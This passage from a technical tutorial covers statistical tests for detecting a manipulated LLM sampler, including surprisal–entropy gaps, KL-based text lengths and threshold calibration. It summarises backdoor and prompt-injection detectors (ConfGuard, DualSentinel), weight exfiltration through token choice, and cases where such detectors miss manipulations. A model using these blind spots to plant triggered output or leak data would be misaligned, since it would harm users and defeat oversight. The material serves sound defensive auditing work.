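As with the transform, wrong settings cause false alarms. If the provider has declared a temperature of 0.7 and the checker assumes 1, unmanipulated text produces a $D$ of −0.127, the same value as the manipulation. If an interface returns only the 20 most probable candidates, rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 makes the entropy too low and raises $D$.

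### How far to trust the standard deviation

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the difference between average surprisal and average entropy shrinks to zero as a model's text gets longer. Their proof requires only that no possible token has a probability below some fixed, tiny minimum. Tokens can depend on one another, and the model's behaviour can change during the text.

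They also warn against treating the calculated standard deviation as a constant. It is random because it depends on which tokens the sampler picked, and these determine the later probabilities. They argue informally from Chebyshev's inequality that a deviation of more than three standard deviations should occur in at most one honest text in nine. If the deviations followed a bell curve, the rate would be about 1 in 370.

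A bell curve approximates the distribution of $D$ reasonably well when many steps have several plausible tokens, but it can be badly wrong for predictable text. Suppose every step has only two candidates, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. Two of the rare tokens in 200 steps put $D$ four standard deviations above zero. An unmanipulated sampler produces two or more in nearly 2% of such texts, whereas under a bell curve only about 3 in 100,000 would go that far. The alarm threshold should therefore be set using texts from an unmanipulated sampler rather than the bell curve.

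### Evidence from real texts

In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) attribute a text to a particular model if the same difference, $D$, is close enough to zero. They count a failure to recognise the model's own text as a missed detection, but in an audit of a sampler it would be a false alarm.

For a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, they prove a limit on how often honest text strays from zero by $t$ or more. For the small values of $t$ that matter here, it is

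$$P(|D| \ge t) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{n\,t^2}{2c^2(\ln K)^2}\right), \qquad c = \frac{4\sqrt{2}}{\ln 2} \approx 8.16$$

The limit falls exponentially with the length of the text, and halving $t$ requires four times as much text for the same guarantee. Vocabulary size matters much less because only its logarithm appears in the formula. The formula holds for every possible set of probabilities, so it is very conservative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $t$ at 0.127, it guarantees a false-alarm rate of 1% only for texts of at least about five million tokens.

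In experiments, the test needed far less text. The researchers took 500 human texts from each of three collections: news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and short stories. They gave the first 30 tokens of each text to a model, which continued it up to 300 tokens. The models were Llama 3 (8B), Qwen (32B) and GPT-NeoX Erebus (20B), which had been trained on novels and stories. The test had to recognise the model's texts while wrongly attributing at most 1% of the human texts to the model.

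The difference between average log-likelihood and entropy had a detection rate of 72% to 100% across the nine combinations of model and collection. Neither measure was as reliable alone, with detection rates of 1% to 100% for log-likelihood and at most 9% for entropy. For Llama 3 on Wikipedia paragraphs, each measure alone caught only 1%, while the difference between them caught 96%. In most cases, the test needed between 30 and 150 tokens to come within two percentage points of its detection rate at 150 tokens, and factual text needed the most.

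These lengths do not apply to auditing a sampler, because the gap between human and machine text is usually much wider than the gap between text sampled at temperatures 1 and 0.7. For these experiments, Radvand and colleagues also used a one-sided version of the test, which accepts any text whose $D$ is below a threshold. Text sampled at too low a temperature has a negative $D$ and would pass easily, so a test for manipulation has to flag both large positive and large negative values.

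Another of their experiments is relevant to detecting when a provider secretly substitutes a different model. They compared four models and attributed each text to the one that gave it the lowest average surprisal. The test missed at most 4% of the texts from Llama 2, Falcon and Qwen, but 14% of Llama 3's news texts and 10% of its Wikipedia texts. They explain this by the similarity between Llama 3 and Llama 2. A substitution is probably hardest to detect when the new model is closely related to the declared one.

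The method can also work with a trusted copy that returns text but no probabilities. The checker gives the copy the text up to each position, draws the next token many times, and estimates the probabilities from the counts. With 1,000 draws per position, or 300,000 for a 300-token text, the method performed nearly as well as the exact calculation in most of the researchers' settings.

### When the difference stays at zero

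If the model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each at every step, both words have a surprisal of 0.693 nats, the same as the entropy. The sampler could choose the same word every time, and the difference between surprisal and entropy would still be zero at every step. More text would not help detect this, because the variance of the difference is also zero.

If the two words are "yes" and "no", or the names of two competing products, always picking the same one completely changes the message without affecting perplexity.

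The guarantee from Radvand and colleagues does not cover a sampler that always picks the same one of two equally likely words. Their limit on false attributions assumes that text from any other source has an expected surprisal that differs from the model's entropy by at least some minimum amount, and this sampler's text does not.

Manipulations can also cancel out over a longer text. If the sampler chooses likely tokens too often at some steps and unlikely tokens too often at others, the negative and positive differences can average to zero.

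The probability integral transform would detect the two-word case if the favoured word always came first in the checker's order, because all the values would then fall below 0.5. If the checker suspects a particular word, they can compare the number of times it appeared with the sum of the probabilities the model gave it. But surprisal can detect changes that other averages miss. The sampler that picked A, B, C and D in 55, 20, 15 and 10% of steps left the average log-rank unchanged but raised the average surprisal from 1.142 to 1.206.

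### Looking at short stretches

An average over a whole text can also hide a brief manipulation. If ten consecutive tokens in a 2,000-token text are each 2 nats more surprising than expected, they raise $D$ by 0.01. With a standard deviation of 0.60 per token, that shift is less than one standard deviation of $D$. In a window of just those ten tokens, the shift is more than ten standard deviations.

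A sliding-window test calculates the statistic for each short stretch of text, moving along one token at a time. A 2,000-token text contains 1,991 overlapping windows of ten tokens, which give an honest text many more chances to produce an extreme value than a single test of the whole text would. The threshold has to allow for this, for example by being based on the largest value found in each honest text.

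Researchers have tried windows of this kind mainly to detect backdoored models. A backdoored model was trained on data that someone tampered with so that a certain word or phrasing in the prompt, the trigger, makes it produce a particular output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *ConfGuard* that such models produce the planted text with unusually steady confidence. In ordinary text, even a confident model soon reaches a point where several continuations are plausible.

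Their detector counts consecutive steps at which the model's top candidate has a probability above 0.99. When the count exceeds ten, the detector raises an alarm and stops the output. This increased the running time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds per answer.

Wang and colleagues tested it on three models with greedy decoding, using five types of trigger and three collections of questions and conversations. For Llama-3.1-8B and a planted command that downloads and runs a malicious script, the results were:

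| Collection | Planted texts caught | Honest texts flagged | Honest texts flagged if the window uses perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social reasoning) | 99.4% | 1.7% | 5.2% |
| UltraChat (conversations) | 99.3% | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 97.0% | 7.8% | 12.1% |

The last column comes from a version that used perplexity over the same window and had a similar detection rate. A window's perplexity can be low even if one of its tokens was uncertain, which may explain the extra alarms.

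The false-alarm rate varied widely and was worst with Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, where the detector flagged 60% of honest answers. The researchers suspect that Qwen was trained on this dataset or a similar one, which would make it more confident. Raising either threshold reduced false alarms, but past a certain point the detector also missed more planted texts.

*DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce these false alarms with a second check. It also considers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. Its detector computes the entropy of the 20 most probable candidates at each step and checks whether the average of the last five values is below 0.01, which corresponds to a top probability of roughly 99.9%. The average must also stay within one standard deviation of the previous window's average. If both conditions hold for six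 steps in a row, the detector stops the output. A shorter run also counts if the answer ends there.

The detector then runs the prompt again with an added instruction to rephrase the request creatively. A harmless answer, such as a well-known quotation, should change, but planted text should come back because the trigger or the hidden instruction is still in the prompt. The detector confirms the alarm only if it finds a second stretch of low entropy.

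The paper's tables show higher false-alarm rates than the near-zero rate described in its summary. For long planted texts, the average false-alarm rate ranged from 4 to 13% across four combinations of model family and dataset, and the rate reached 16% for Llama-2-13B on the Alpaca collection. With GPT-4o, it was 4.8% on Alpaca and zero on a collection of news articles. Detection rates were mostly above 90%.

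Pang and colleagues also ran ConfGuard in the same tests and got average false-alarm rates of 16 to 33%, much higher than most of the rates its developers had reported. ConfGuard detected almost none of the planted texts as short as "Trump is mediocre", because such a sentence ends before the counter can pass ten. DualSentinel detected 92% of these short texts.

Neither detector would be a reliable test of a sampler, because both measure the model's confidence without comparing the sampler's choices with the model's probabilities. A backdoor changes those probabilities, and the sampler then draws from them correctly. If a manipulated sampler instead forces a fixed sentence into the text, the first words will probably have high surprisal under the reference model at steps with ordinary entropy, which is the opposite of a long confident stretch.

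ConfGuard's sliding window can still be used, with surprisal minus entropy as the statistic. This change avoids the main cause of ConfGuard's false alarms, which is that an unmanipulated model has low surprisal when it produces a standard phrase. Entropy is also low in that case, so the difference stays near zero.

### Repeated phrases and loops

A common measure of repetition is the 4-gram rate. A 4-gram is a sequence of four consecutive tokens, and a text of $n$ tokens contains $n-3$ of them. The rate is the share that have already occurred earlier in the text:

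$$R_4 = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different 4-grams}}{n-3}$$

If each word is one token, "the cat sat on the mat and the cat sat on the rug" has ten 4-grams. "The cat sat on" and "cat sat on the" each occur twice, so 2 of the 10 repeat an earlier 4-gram, a rate of 20%.

The repetition rate of honest text depends on length, because later tokens have more earlier text to match. If any two 4-grams in a text have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the same, the expected rate is about 0.25% for 500 tokens and 1% for 2,000. Real text repeats less evenly, but its rate also rises with length. The rate depends on genre too. Contracts reuse defined phrases, program code repeats its constructions, and songs have choruses, while a short story may have almost no repeated 4-grams. A single limit for all texts would mostly separate contracts from stories, so the checker should compare texts of the same length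 that answer the same prompts.

The paper by Holtzman and colleagues that introduced top-p sampling made repetition a well-known problem. It showed that low temperatures and other methods that favour the most probable text could make models produce bland passages or repeat themselves endlessly. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) explains that once a phrase has occurred, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring, and each repeat raises that probability further. Greedy decoding always takes the top candidate, so it cannot leave the loop before the text reaches its maximum length. *LoopGuard* (2026) likewise describes loops as a self-reinforcing, low-entropy state.

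Loops lower perplexity because the repeated tokens have low surprisal. Suppose the first 200 tokens of a text have an average surprisal of 2 nats, and the text then repeats a ten-token sentence 30 times with an average surprisal of 0.02 nats. Perplexity is 7.4 for the first 200 tokens and 2.3 for the whole text. The 4-gram repetition rate also rises to about 58%. The low perplexity and the high repetition rate come from the same loop, so they should not count as separate evidence.

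A loop alone does not prove manipulation either. Surprisal and entropy are both low inside a loop, so $D$ moves very little, and a sampler with a declared temperature of zero can get stuck in one even when it is working correctly. How long the loop lasts can be more informative. If the model gives a 1% probability to leaving the loop at each token, an honest sampler at temperature 1 leaves after about 100 tokens on average and has a 5% chance of staying for 300. Much longer loops suggest that the sampler is suppressing the less probable tokens.

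How often models loop without manipulated sampling has also changed over time. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions, but reports that severe looping has returned with reasoning models. The paper suggests that the frequent backtracking and reconsidering in their training examples makes loops more likely. A looping rate that would suggest manipulation in one model may therefore be normal in another.

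The 4-gram rate can also miss loops. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) points out that reasoning models often repeat the same ideas in different words, which simple checks for repeated phrases miss. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes models that spend thousands of tokens rephrasing the same uncertain fact without settling it.

An unusually low repetition rate can also indicate manipulation, for example if the sampler applies an undeclared repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already occurred. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* found that a penalty of 1.15 or more reduced loops in several cases, but that a strong penalty damaged ordinary wording. At 1.30, the refusal "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus".

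Such a substitution has high surprisal even though the model's next-token distribution has low entropy. Radvand and colleagues note that a penalty can raise surprisal without a matching rise in entropy. If the provider has declared a penalty but the checker leaves it out of the calculation, text sampled as declared will have a positive $D$ and can look manipulated.

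## What does KL divergence measure, and how much text does it need?

Ranks, surprisal and repetition each respond to some manipulations and miss others. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence directly measures how much a manipulation changes the probabilities. A checker can use it to estimate how many tokens even the best possible test would need to detect the manipulation.

Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ under the declared settings and $q_i$ the probability with which the manipulated sampler picks it. The divergence of $q$ from $p$ is

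$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the four-candidate example, lowering the temperature to 0.7 multiplies the probability of A by 1.178, B by 0.946, C by 0.703 and D by 0.439. The logarithms of these factors are 0.163, −0.055, −0.353 and −0.823. The KL divergence is their average, weighted by how often the manipulated sampler picks each token (0.589, 0.284, 0.105 and 0.022), which is about 0.025 nats.

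A report of a KL value is incomplete without its direction, because swapping the two distributions can change the value. Here the swap gives $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is about 0.029 nats and close to $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ because the manipulation is small. But if the sampler never picks A, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.693 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite, because a single A in the text rules out this manipulation. Conversely, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite if the sampler can pick a token that the declared settings exclude.

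### Three quantities with the same name

A report on a suspect sampler may use "KL" for any of three measurements:

| What the KL compares | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| Next-token distributions after the same preceding text | Every candidate's probability from the reference model, and the probability with which the suspect system picks it |
| Rank histograms | The text, its prompt, the reference model and an honest baseline |
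| Word counts of two texts | Only the two texts |

The next-token divergence describes the manipulation most directly. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define the divergence between two models as a sum over every possible text. Nobody can calculate that sum exactly for large models, because there are infinitely many texts. But it splits into next-token steps, so one can estimate it by sampling a text, calculating the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position, and adding up the results.

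The simpler method uses only the sampled tokens and averages $\ln(q/p)$ over them. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative. At temperature 0.7 in the example, a single token's value has a standard deviation of 0.21 nats, about eight times the divergence itself. A checker would need around 7,000 tokens to reduce the error to a tenth of the true value. The step-by-step method gives exactly 0.025 from one step. Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than that of the simple average. The variance was substantially lower in their experiment comparing GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews.

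Both methods require $q$ as well as $p$, but the text provides only one token from $q$ at each position, and the same preceding text usually does not recur. The reference model gives each token's surprisal, but the average surprisal of a manipulated text is the sum of two unknowns, the entropy of $q$ and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. At temperature 0.7, these are 0.990 and 0.025 nats, and the checker can measure only their total, 1.016. For the sampler that always picks "yes" when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, they are 0 and 0.693 nats, and the total is the same as under honest sampling.

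Some interfaces provide part of the missing information. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of accessible OpenRouter endpoints returned between 5 and 20 log probabilities per token. It proposes sending the same short prompt repeatedly and tracking these values for the first output token, since compressing or retraining a model usually changes all its weights. The method has to allow for numerical noise, and it can't detect a manipulated sampler if the provider records the log probabilities before the sampler runs, because the sampler then has no effect on them.

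People who compare a compressed model with the original have both distributions, but often keep only part of each. The vocabulary of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 248,320 tokens, and *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) calculates that storing one full distribution takes about 485 kilobytes, compared with 480 bytes for the top 60 candidates. The paper rescales each shortened list to add up to 1. A token on the original's list but missing from the compressed model's would make the divergence infinite, so the paper substitutes a fixed minimum log probability. The result depends on the length of the list and on that minimum, and is not comparable with a divergence over the whole vocabulary.

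Rounding can distort small values too. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that converting logits from one 16-bit number format to another before the calculation changed the measured divergence of 8-bit models by 31 to 124%. It recommends keeping the logits in the format the model produced.

The KL divergence between rank histograms can be computed without access to $q$, but it has the same weaknesses as the histograms. For the two honest texts on different subjects compared earlier, the next-token divergence is zero, but the divergence of the more predictable text's histogram from the other's is 0.052 nats, twice the effect of lowering the temperature to 0.7. For the faulty sampler that picks ranks in fixed proportions, the divergence between histograms is zero, even though the next-token divergence averages 0.19 nats per token.

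Word counts require the least information, but they are the weakest evidence about the sampler. A change of subject or chance variation can alter them enough to obscure the effect of any manipulation.

### From divergence to text length

Suppose the checker suspects a particular manipulation and therefore knows both $p$ and $q$. They can calculate how many times more probable the text is under the manipulated sampler than under the honest one:

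$$L = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{q_t(x_t)}{p_t(x_t)}$$

In the example at temperature 0.7, every A multiplies this likelihood ratio $L$ by 1.178, every B by 0.946, and so on. The average of $L$ over all honest texts is exactly 1, because weighting $q/p$ by $p$ gives $q$, and the probabilities $q$ add up to 1. If more than 5% of honest texts had a ratio of 20 or more, the average would exceed 1, so an alarm at 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

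In manipulated text, the logarithm of the ratio grows by $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ per token on average. At 0.025 per token, it reaches ln 20, or 3.0, after about 120 tokens.

The Chernoff–Stein lemma says that no other test does fundamentally better in the long run. Let $\alpha_n$ be the lowest false-alarm rate that any test can achieve with $n$ tokens while it keeps the share of missed manipulations below some fixed level. Then

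$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha_n} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

The false-alarm rate falls exponentially as the text gets longer, at a rate equal to the divergence per token. Tan (2015), in *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities*, instead states the lemma with the false-alarm rate fixed and the miss rate falling. The relevant divergence is then $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, and at 0.029 nats per token, a miss rate of 5% requires about 100 tokens.

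A monitor can also update $L$ after every token and raise the alarm the first time $L$ passes 20. According to *The Type-II Error of Test Supermartingales* (2026), the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% however long the monitor runs. The test's miss rate cannot fall faster than the lemma's bound.

The word-group manipulation shows how the calculation works when only a small part of the text changes. Suppose an honest sampler picks a word from a certain group, say the names of one company's products, at 1% of steps. The odds are 1 to 99. If someone doubles them to 2 to 99, the group's share rises to 1.98%. The ratios between words inside the group stay the same, as do those outside it, so the divergence over the whole vocabulary is the same as for two categories:

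$$0.0198\,\ln\frac{0.0198}{0.01} + 0.9802\,\ln\frac{0.9802}{0.99} \approx 0.0038$$

The formula then gives about 790 tokens. An honest text of that length contains about 8 words from the group and a manipulated one about 16. Raising an alarm at 14 or more of these words flags roughly 3% of honest texts and 70% of manipulated ones.

The table applies the formula to this and the earlier manipulations, for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

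| What changes | KL per token (nats) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| A removed | 0.693 | 5 |
| B and D favoured | 0.123 | 24 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.025 | 120 |
| Odds of a 1% word group doubled | 0.0038 | 790 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.0016 | 1,900 |
| Random choice of A or B in 1% of steps | 0.000017 | 180,000 |

The case where the sampler never picks A is easy to check by hand. An honest sampler avoids A five times in a row with probability 1/32, or about 3%. At 0.5 nats per token, the formula gives six tokens, which is relevant to a later claim that divergences below 0.5 are hard to detect. If the divergence is zero, as when someone replaces only the random numbers, no amount of text is enough to detect the change.

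These lengths are for the best test of each manipulation, and other tests can need far more text. When the sampler favours B and D, a test that flags any 24-token text containing at least 13 of those two tokens in total will flag 4% of unmanipulated texts and 77% of manipulated ones. A test based on the difference between surprisal and entropy needs about 160 tokens to do as well.

### What the formula assumes

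The lemma describes very long texts, and 120 tokens is short. With 120 tokens and an alarm set to flag exactly 5% of honest texts, the best test catches about 80% of texts sampled at temperature 0.7. To catch 95%, it needs about 200 tokens. Tan gives a correction, due to Strassen, that grows with the square root of the length, so for a very long text it is small compared with the main term. But the formula always gives the length at which the total divergence is only ln(1/α), or 3.0 nats at 5%, and there the correction is about as large as the main term. Detecting a weaker manipulation takes more text, but the formula is no more accurate at that length. A checker can still use it to decide whether to collect hundreds of tokens or hundreds of thousands.

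It also assumes that the checker knows $q$. In practice they might suspect that the temperature was lowered without knowing its value, or that some group of words is favoured without knowing which ones. The alternative hypothesis is then a set of distributions, and small numerical differences between honest systems make the null hypothesis a set too. *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications* (2025) extends the theory to this case. A test that has to work for every distribution in a set can do no better than the best test for the hardest one, so if the set includes arbitrarily small changes, no amount of text guarantees that all of them will be detected.

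If a checker tries only 1,000 word groups and wants a total false-alarm rate of 5%, each group can have a rate of 0.005%. This raises the required length only from 790 to about 2,600 tokens, because the length depends on the logarithm of the rate. But there are vastly more than 1,000 possible groups.

The table's figures are also for text in which every step is alike. If steps differ but are independent, a result in Tan shows that the average divergence per step replaces the single value. Tokens in a text depend on one another, and *The Generalized Chernoff-Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples* (2025) extends the lemma to correlated observations. The checker still has to find the right average. Suppose that 20% of steps are like the open steps in the example, while at the other 80% one candidate has a probability of 0.999. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 barely changes the near-certain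 steps, so the average divergence falls to 0.0057 nats and the required length rises to about 530 tokens.

The same applies to the word group. If its words can occur at only 5% of the steps, with a probability of 20% at each of those steps, their overall share is still 1%. Doubling the odds at those steps raises the probability to a third, which gives an average divergence of 0.0024 nats and a required length of about 1,200 tokens.

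### Why word counts give inflated values

The obvious way to estimate a divergence from counts is to put the observed shares into the formula as if they were the true probabilities. This plug-in estimate is too high on average. Even without manipulation, the observed shares differ from the expected ones by chance, and because KL divergence cannot be negative, any such difference raises the estimate above zero.

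For honest text compared with a known distribution over $K$ categories, the average excess is approximately

$$\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

With four rank bins, the upward bias in the KL estimate is 0.0125 nats at 120 tokens, half the effect of lowering the temperature to 0.7. The bias falls to 0.003 at 500 tokens and to less than 0.001 at 2,000, which is negligible for most purposes.

With thousands of word types, the excess is very large. If honest text draws from 5,000 equally common words, the plug-in estimate for a 500-token text averages about 2.4 nats, even though the true divergence is zero. The formula predicts 5.0 nats because it comes from an approximation that requires every category to have occurred many times, and here most words have not occurred at all. For the related problem of estimating entropy, *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*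 (2014) proves that the plug-in method's worst-case error does not shrink to zero unless the sample grows faster than the number of categories.

Real vocabularies make this worse because longer texts keep adding new words. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, studied the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure related to KL divergence that compares each of two distributions with their average. When they drew two samples from the same distribution, the estimated divergence was above zero on average, even though the true divergence was zero.

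They calculate that if the frequency of the $r$-th most common word is proportional to $r^{-\gamma}$, the excess shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1+1/\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of words. With $\gamma = 1.5$, ten times as much text reduces the excess by a factor of 2.2, compared with a factor of 10 for a fixed vocabulary. They also tried three more sophisticated entropy estimators and found the same slow decline.

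A long baseline does not make up for a short suspect text. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives an approximation for the Jensen–Shannon divergence in which each text contributes an error proportional to its vocabulary size divided by its length, so the shorter text usually contributes most of the error.

### Zero counts and better estimates

If the suspect text contains a word that never occurs in the baseline, its estimated baseline probability is zero and the estimated KL is infinite. This happens with almost any pair of real texts.

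Smoothing avoids this by adding a small number to every count in the baseline, but the choice of number affects the result. Suppose the baseline has 10,000 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. Adding 1 to each count adds 50,000 imaginary tokens, while adding 0.01 adds only 500. A word that occurs once in a 500-token text and never in the baseline then contributes 0.010 nats to the KL if the added number is 1, and 0.015 if it is 0.01. With either number, three such words contribute more than the 0.025 nats from lowering the temperature to 0.7. Two smoothed values are comparable only if the added number, the vocabulary and the text lengths are the same.

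The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, because the average of two distributions includes every word that occurs in either, but it still has the upward bias. Gerlach and colleagues found that a version giving more weight to common words was the most robust, with an error that falls in proportion to $1/N$. *Generalized Entropies and the Similarity of Texts* (Altmann, Dias and Gerlach, 2016) shows that each version depends mostly on words in a particular range of frequencies. The robust version therefore loses most of the sensitivity to rare words, including any that a manipulated sampler favours.

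Better estimators cannot remove the problem entirely. When both distributions are unknown, *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) proves that no estimator of KL has a bounded worst-case error, even with only two categories, because a probability too small to show up in the sample can change the divergence by any amount. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) reaches the same conclusion and shows that estimation becomes possible if the ratio $q/p$ has a known upper limit. A sampler that doubles the odds of a group meets this condition, with a limit of 2.

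With such a limit, the best estimators need a suspect text much longer than $S/\ln S$ tokens, where $S$ is the number of categories, and a baseline much longer than that threshold multiplied by the limit. For 10,000 word types and a limit of 10, the two thresholds are about 1,100 and 11,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors that the theory does not specify. The plug-in method with smoothing needs about $\ln S$ times as much text, which is about nine times as much in this example.

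The simplest correction to the plug-in entropy, Miller–Madow, adds the number of observed categories minus one, divided by twice the sample size. For the whole of *Moby Dick*, which has 210,321 words, 16,509 of them distinct, this correction is still 0.04 nats. Estimators designed for large vocabularies estimate entropy well. In *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, Ma and Yang (2025) tested several on samples of 10 to 1,000 words from the novel. Their own method was considerably more accurate than the others, but they gave it the number of distinct words in the whole book, which a checker would have to estimate.

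These methods also estimate entropy, which does not depend on which word has which frequency. If a sampler swapped the frequencies of two product names, the entropy would stay the same, but the KL divergence from the honest distribution would change. The methods can help estimate the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is a combination of three entropies, but they do not estimate KL itself.

Coarser bins are often the most practical remedy because they reduce $K$ and with it the bias, but they can also discard evidence. Under Tan's data-processing inequality, merging categories never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. If the checker puts B, C and D into one bin, the divergence at temperature 0.7 falls from 0.025 to 0.016 nats, and the text needed rises from 120 to about 190 tokens. When the sampler favours B and D, bins of {A, B} and {C, D} reduce the divergence from 0.123 to 0.0015,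 while bins of {B, D} and {A, C} leave it unchanged.

Before looking at the text, the checker therefore has to choose bins that fit the suspected manipulation. Two bins are enough for the word group with an honest share of 1%. At 790 tokens, the divergence estimate has a bias of about 0.0006 nats, compared with a true divergence of 0.0038 nats.

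## How should alarm thresholds be set?

A statistic rarely equals its expected value exactly, even on honest text, so a checker has to know how large a value chance alone produces before raising an alarm. The most dependable way to find out is to measure the statistic on honest texts.

### Calibration

The checker first fixes everything that can affect the statistic: the model, the declared settings, the pool of prompts, the text length and the exact formula, including any bins or smoothing. They then generate the honest baseline texts, compute the statistic for each, and set the threshold so that the chosen share of them, say 1%, lies beyond it. Finally, they run the test on honest texts that were not used in any earlier step.

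The last step guards against the common mistake of partly fitting the test to the baseline texts. If someone tries ten ways of binning the ranks and keeps the one that looks best on the baseline, the false-alarm rate will probably be higher on new texts. The check needs many fresh honest texts. If 100 raise no alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 1,000 texts, anything from about 4 to 17 alarms is compatible with a rate of 1%.

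*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same order for phishing filters: freeze the filter, calibrate it on fresh legitimate emails, and recalibrate after any change to the model or its instructions. A filter can raise more false alarms than intended when the baseline doesn't match the emails it screens. One classifier in the paper, calibrated on legitimate emails from the company Enron with a target of 1%, flagged 2.1% of the legitimate emails in another collection. A change in what users ask about could likewise increase false alarms in a test of a language model's sampler.

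The baseline must also include the numerical noise of normal operation. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) examines how to detect a compromised server that leaks data through its choice of tokens. The researchers replayed honest responses from four models with the original seeds and found that 0.4 to 1.75% of tokens differed. They treat this noise as a property of the model and its serving software together, and calibrate each deployment separately. If a checker generates the baseline on the machine that runs the reference model, the baseline will match the reference too closely, and ordinary text from the provider's servers will look suspicious.

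Taking the baseline from the provider's live service carries the opposite risk. If the sampler was already faulty, the threshold will incorporate the fault and the test won't flag it. The safest baseline comes from a trusted machine with the same hardware and software as the provider's.

### Ranking a text among honest ones

A checker can turn the baseline directly into a p-value. If $n$ is the number of honest texts and $b$ the number whose statistic is at least as extreme as the suspect text's, then

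$$p = \frac{1+b}{n+1}$$

A test with a false-alarm rate of 1% flags the suspect text if $p$ is 0.01 or less, which requires at least 99 honest baseline texts. If the suspect text is honest too, it and the $n$ baseline texts are equally likely to be the most extreme, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding all the others when $n = 99$. If there are only 98 baseline texts, the test can never raise an alarm because the smallest possible p-value is 1/99, which is above 0.01.

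The 1 in the numerator counts the suspect text itself. The same formula applies to permutation tests, which compare the data with random rearrangements of it. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that adding the 1 is equivalent to including the original arrangement among the random ones. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), many software packages omit the 1 and can return p-values of exactly zero. With 100 honest texts, the shortcut $b/n$ is 0.01 or less when at most one of them is as extreme as the suspect text. If the suspect text is also honest, this happens 2 times in 101, so the false-alarm rate is about twice the intended 1%.

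When an honest text ties with the text being tested, the formula counts it as equally extreme. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its target but can greatly reduce power. If 10% of honest texts contain no repeated 4-grams, a tested text with none has a p-value of about 0.1 or more, so a test at the 1% level cannot flag it for having too few.

Bista and colleagues found this problem when they used language models to score emails for phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different scores. A threshold chosen for a 1% false-alarm rate on one set of emails flagged 4.0% of the legitimate emails in another set. The rank-based p-value flagged only 0.8% but lowered the detection rate from 94% to 88%. For GPT-4o, which used ten scores, detection fell from 89% to 56% with the p-value. The two methods gave nearly the same result with a classifier that produced 1,176 different scores, so the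 advantage of ranking came mostly from how it handled coarse scores.

### When the baseline is unlucky

The p-value's guarantee holds only on average over all the baselines the checker might have generated. In practice, the checker generates one baseline and uses it for thousands of texts. If that baseline's highest values happen to be low, the threshold is too low for all of those texts.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact distribution of the false-alarm rate across baselines of $n$ honest texts. For a statistic without ties and a target rate $\alpha$, it is a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 99 honest texts and a target of 1%, about 14% of baselines have a true rate above 2%, and 5% have one above 3%. With 999 texts, only about 0.5% of baselines have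 a rate above 2%.

The email experiments showed a similar spread. When Bista and colleagues drew different calibration sets of 100 emails, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. They recommend using at least 1,000. The test cannot work at all with fewer than 99.

A checker who wants more than a guarantee that holds on average across baselines can correct the p-values upwards. With 1,000 honest texts, one correction from Bates and colleagues raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The corrected p-values are valid for at least 90% of baselines. The correction reduces power somewhat, because a text has to be more extreme to reach the same p-value.

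### Thresholds depend on length

A fixed number cannot serve as the threshold for texts of every length, because chance differences shrink as texts get longer. For two samples of $n$ independent tokens each, the KS statistic exceeds the following value in about 5% of honest comparisons:

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

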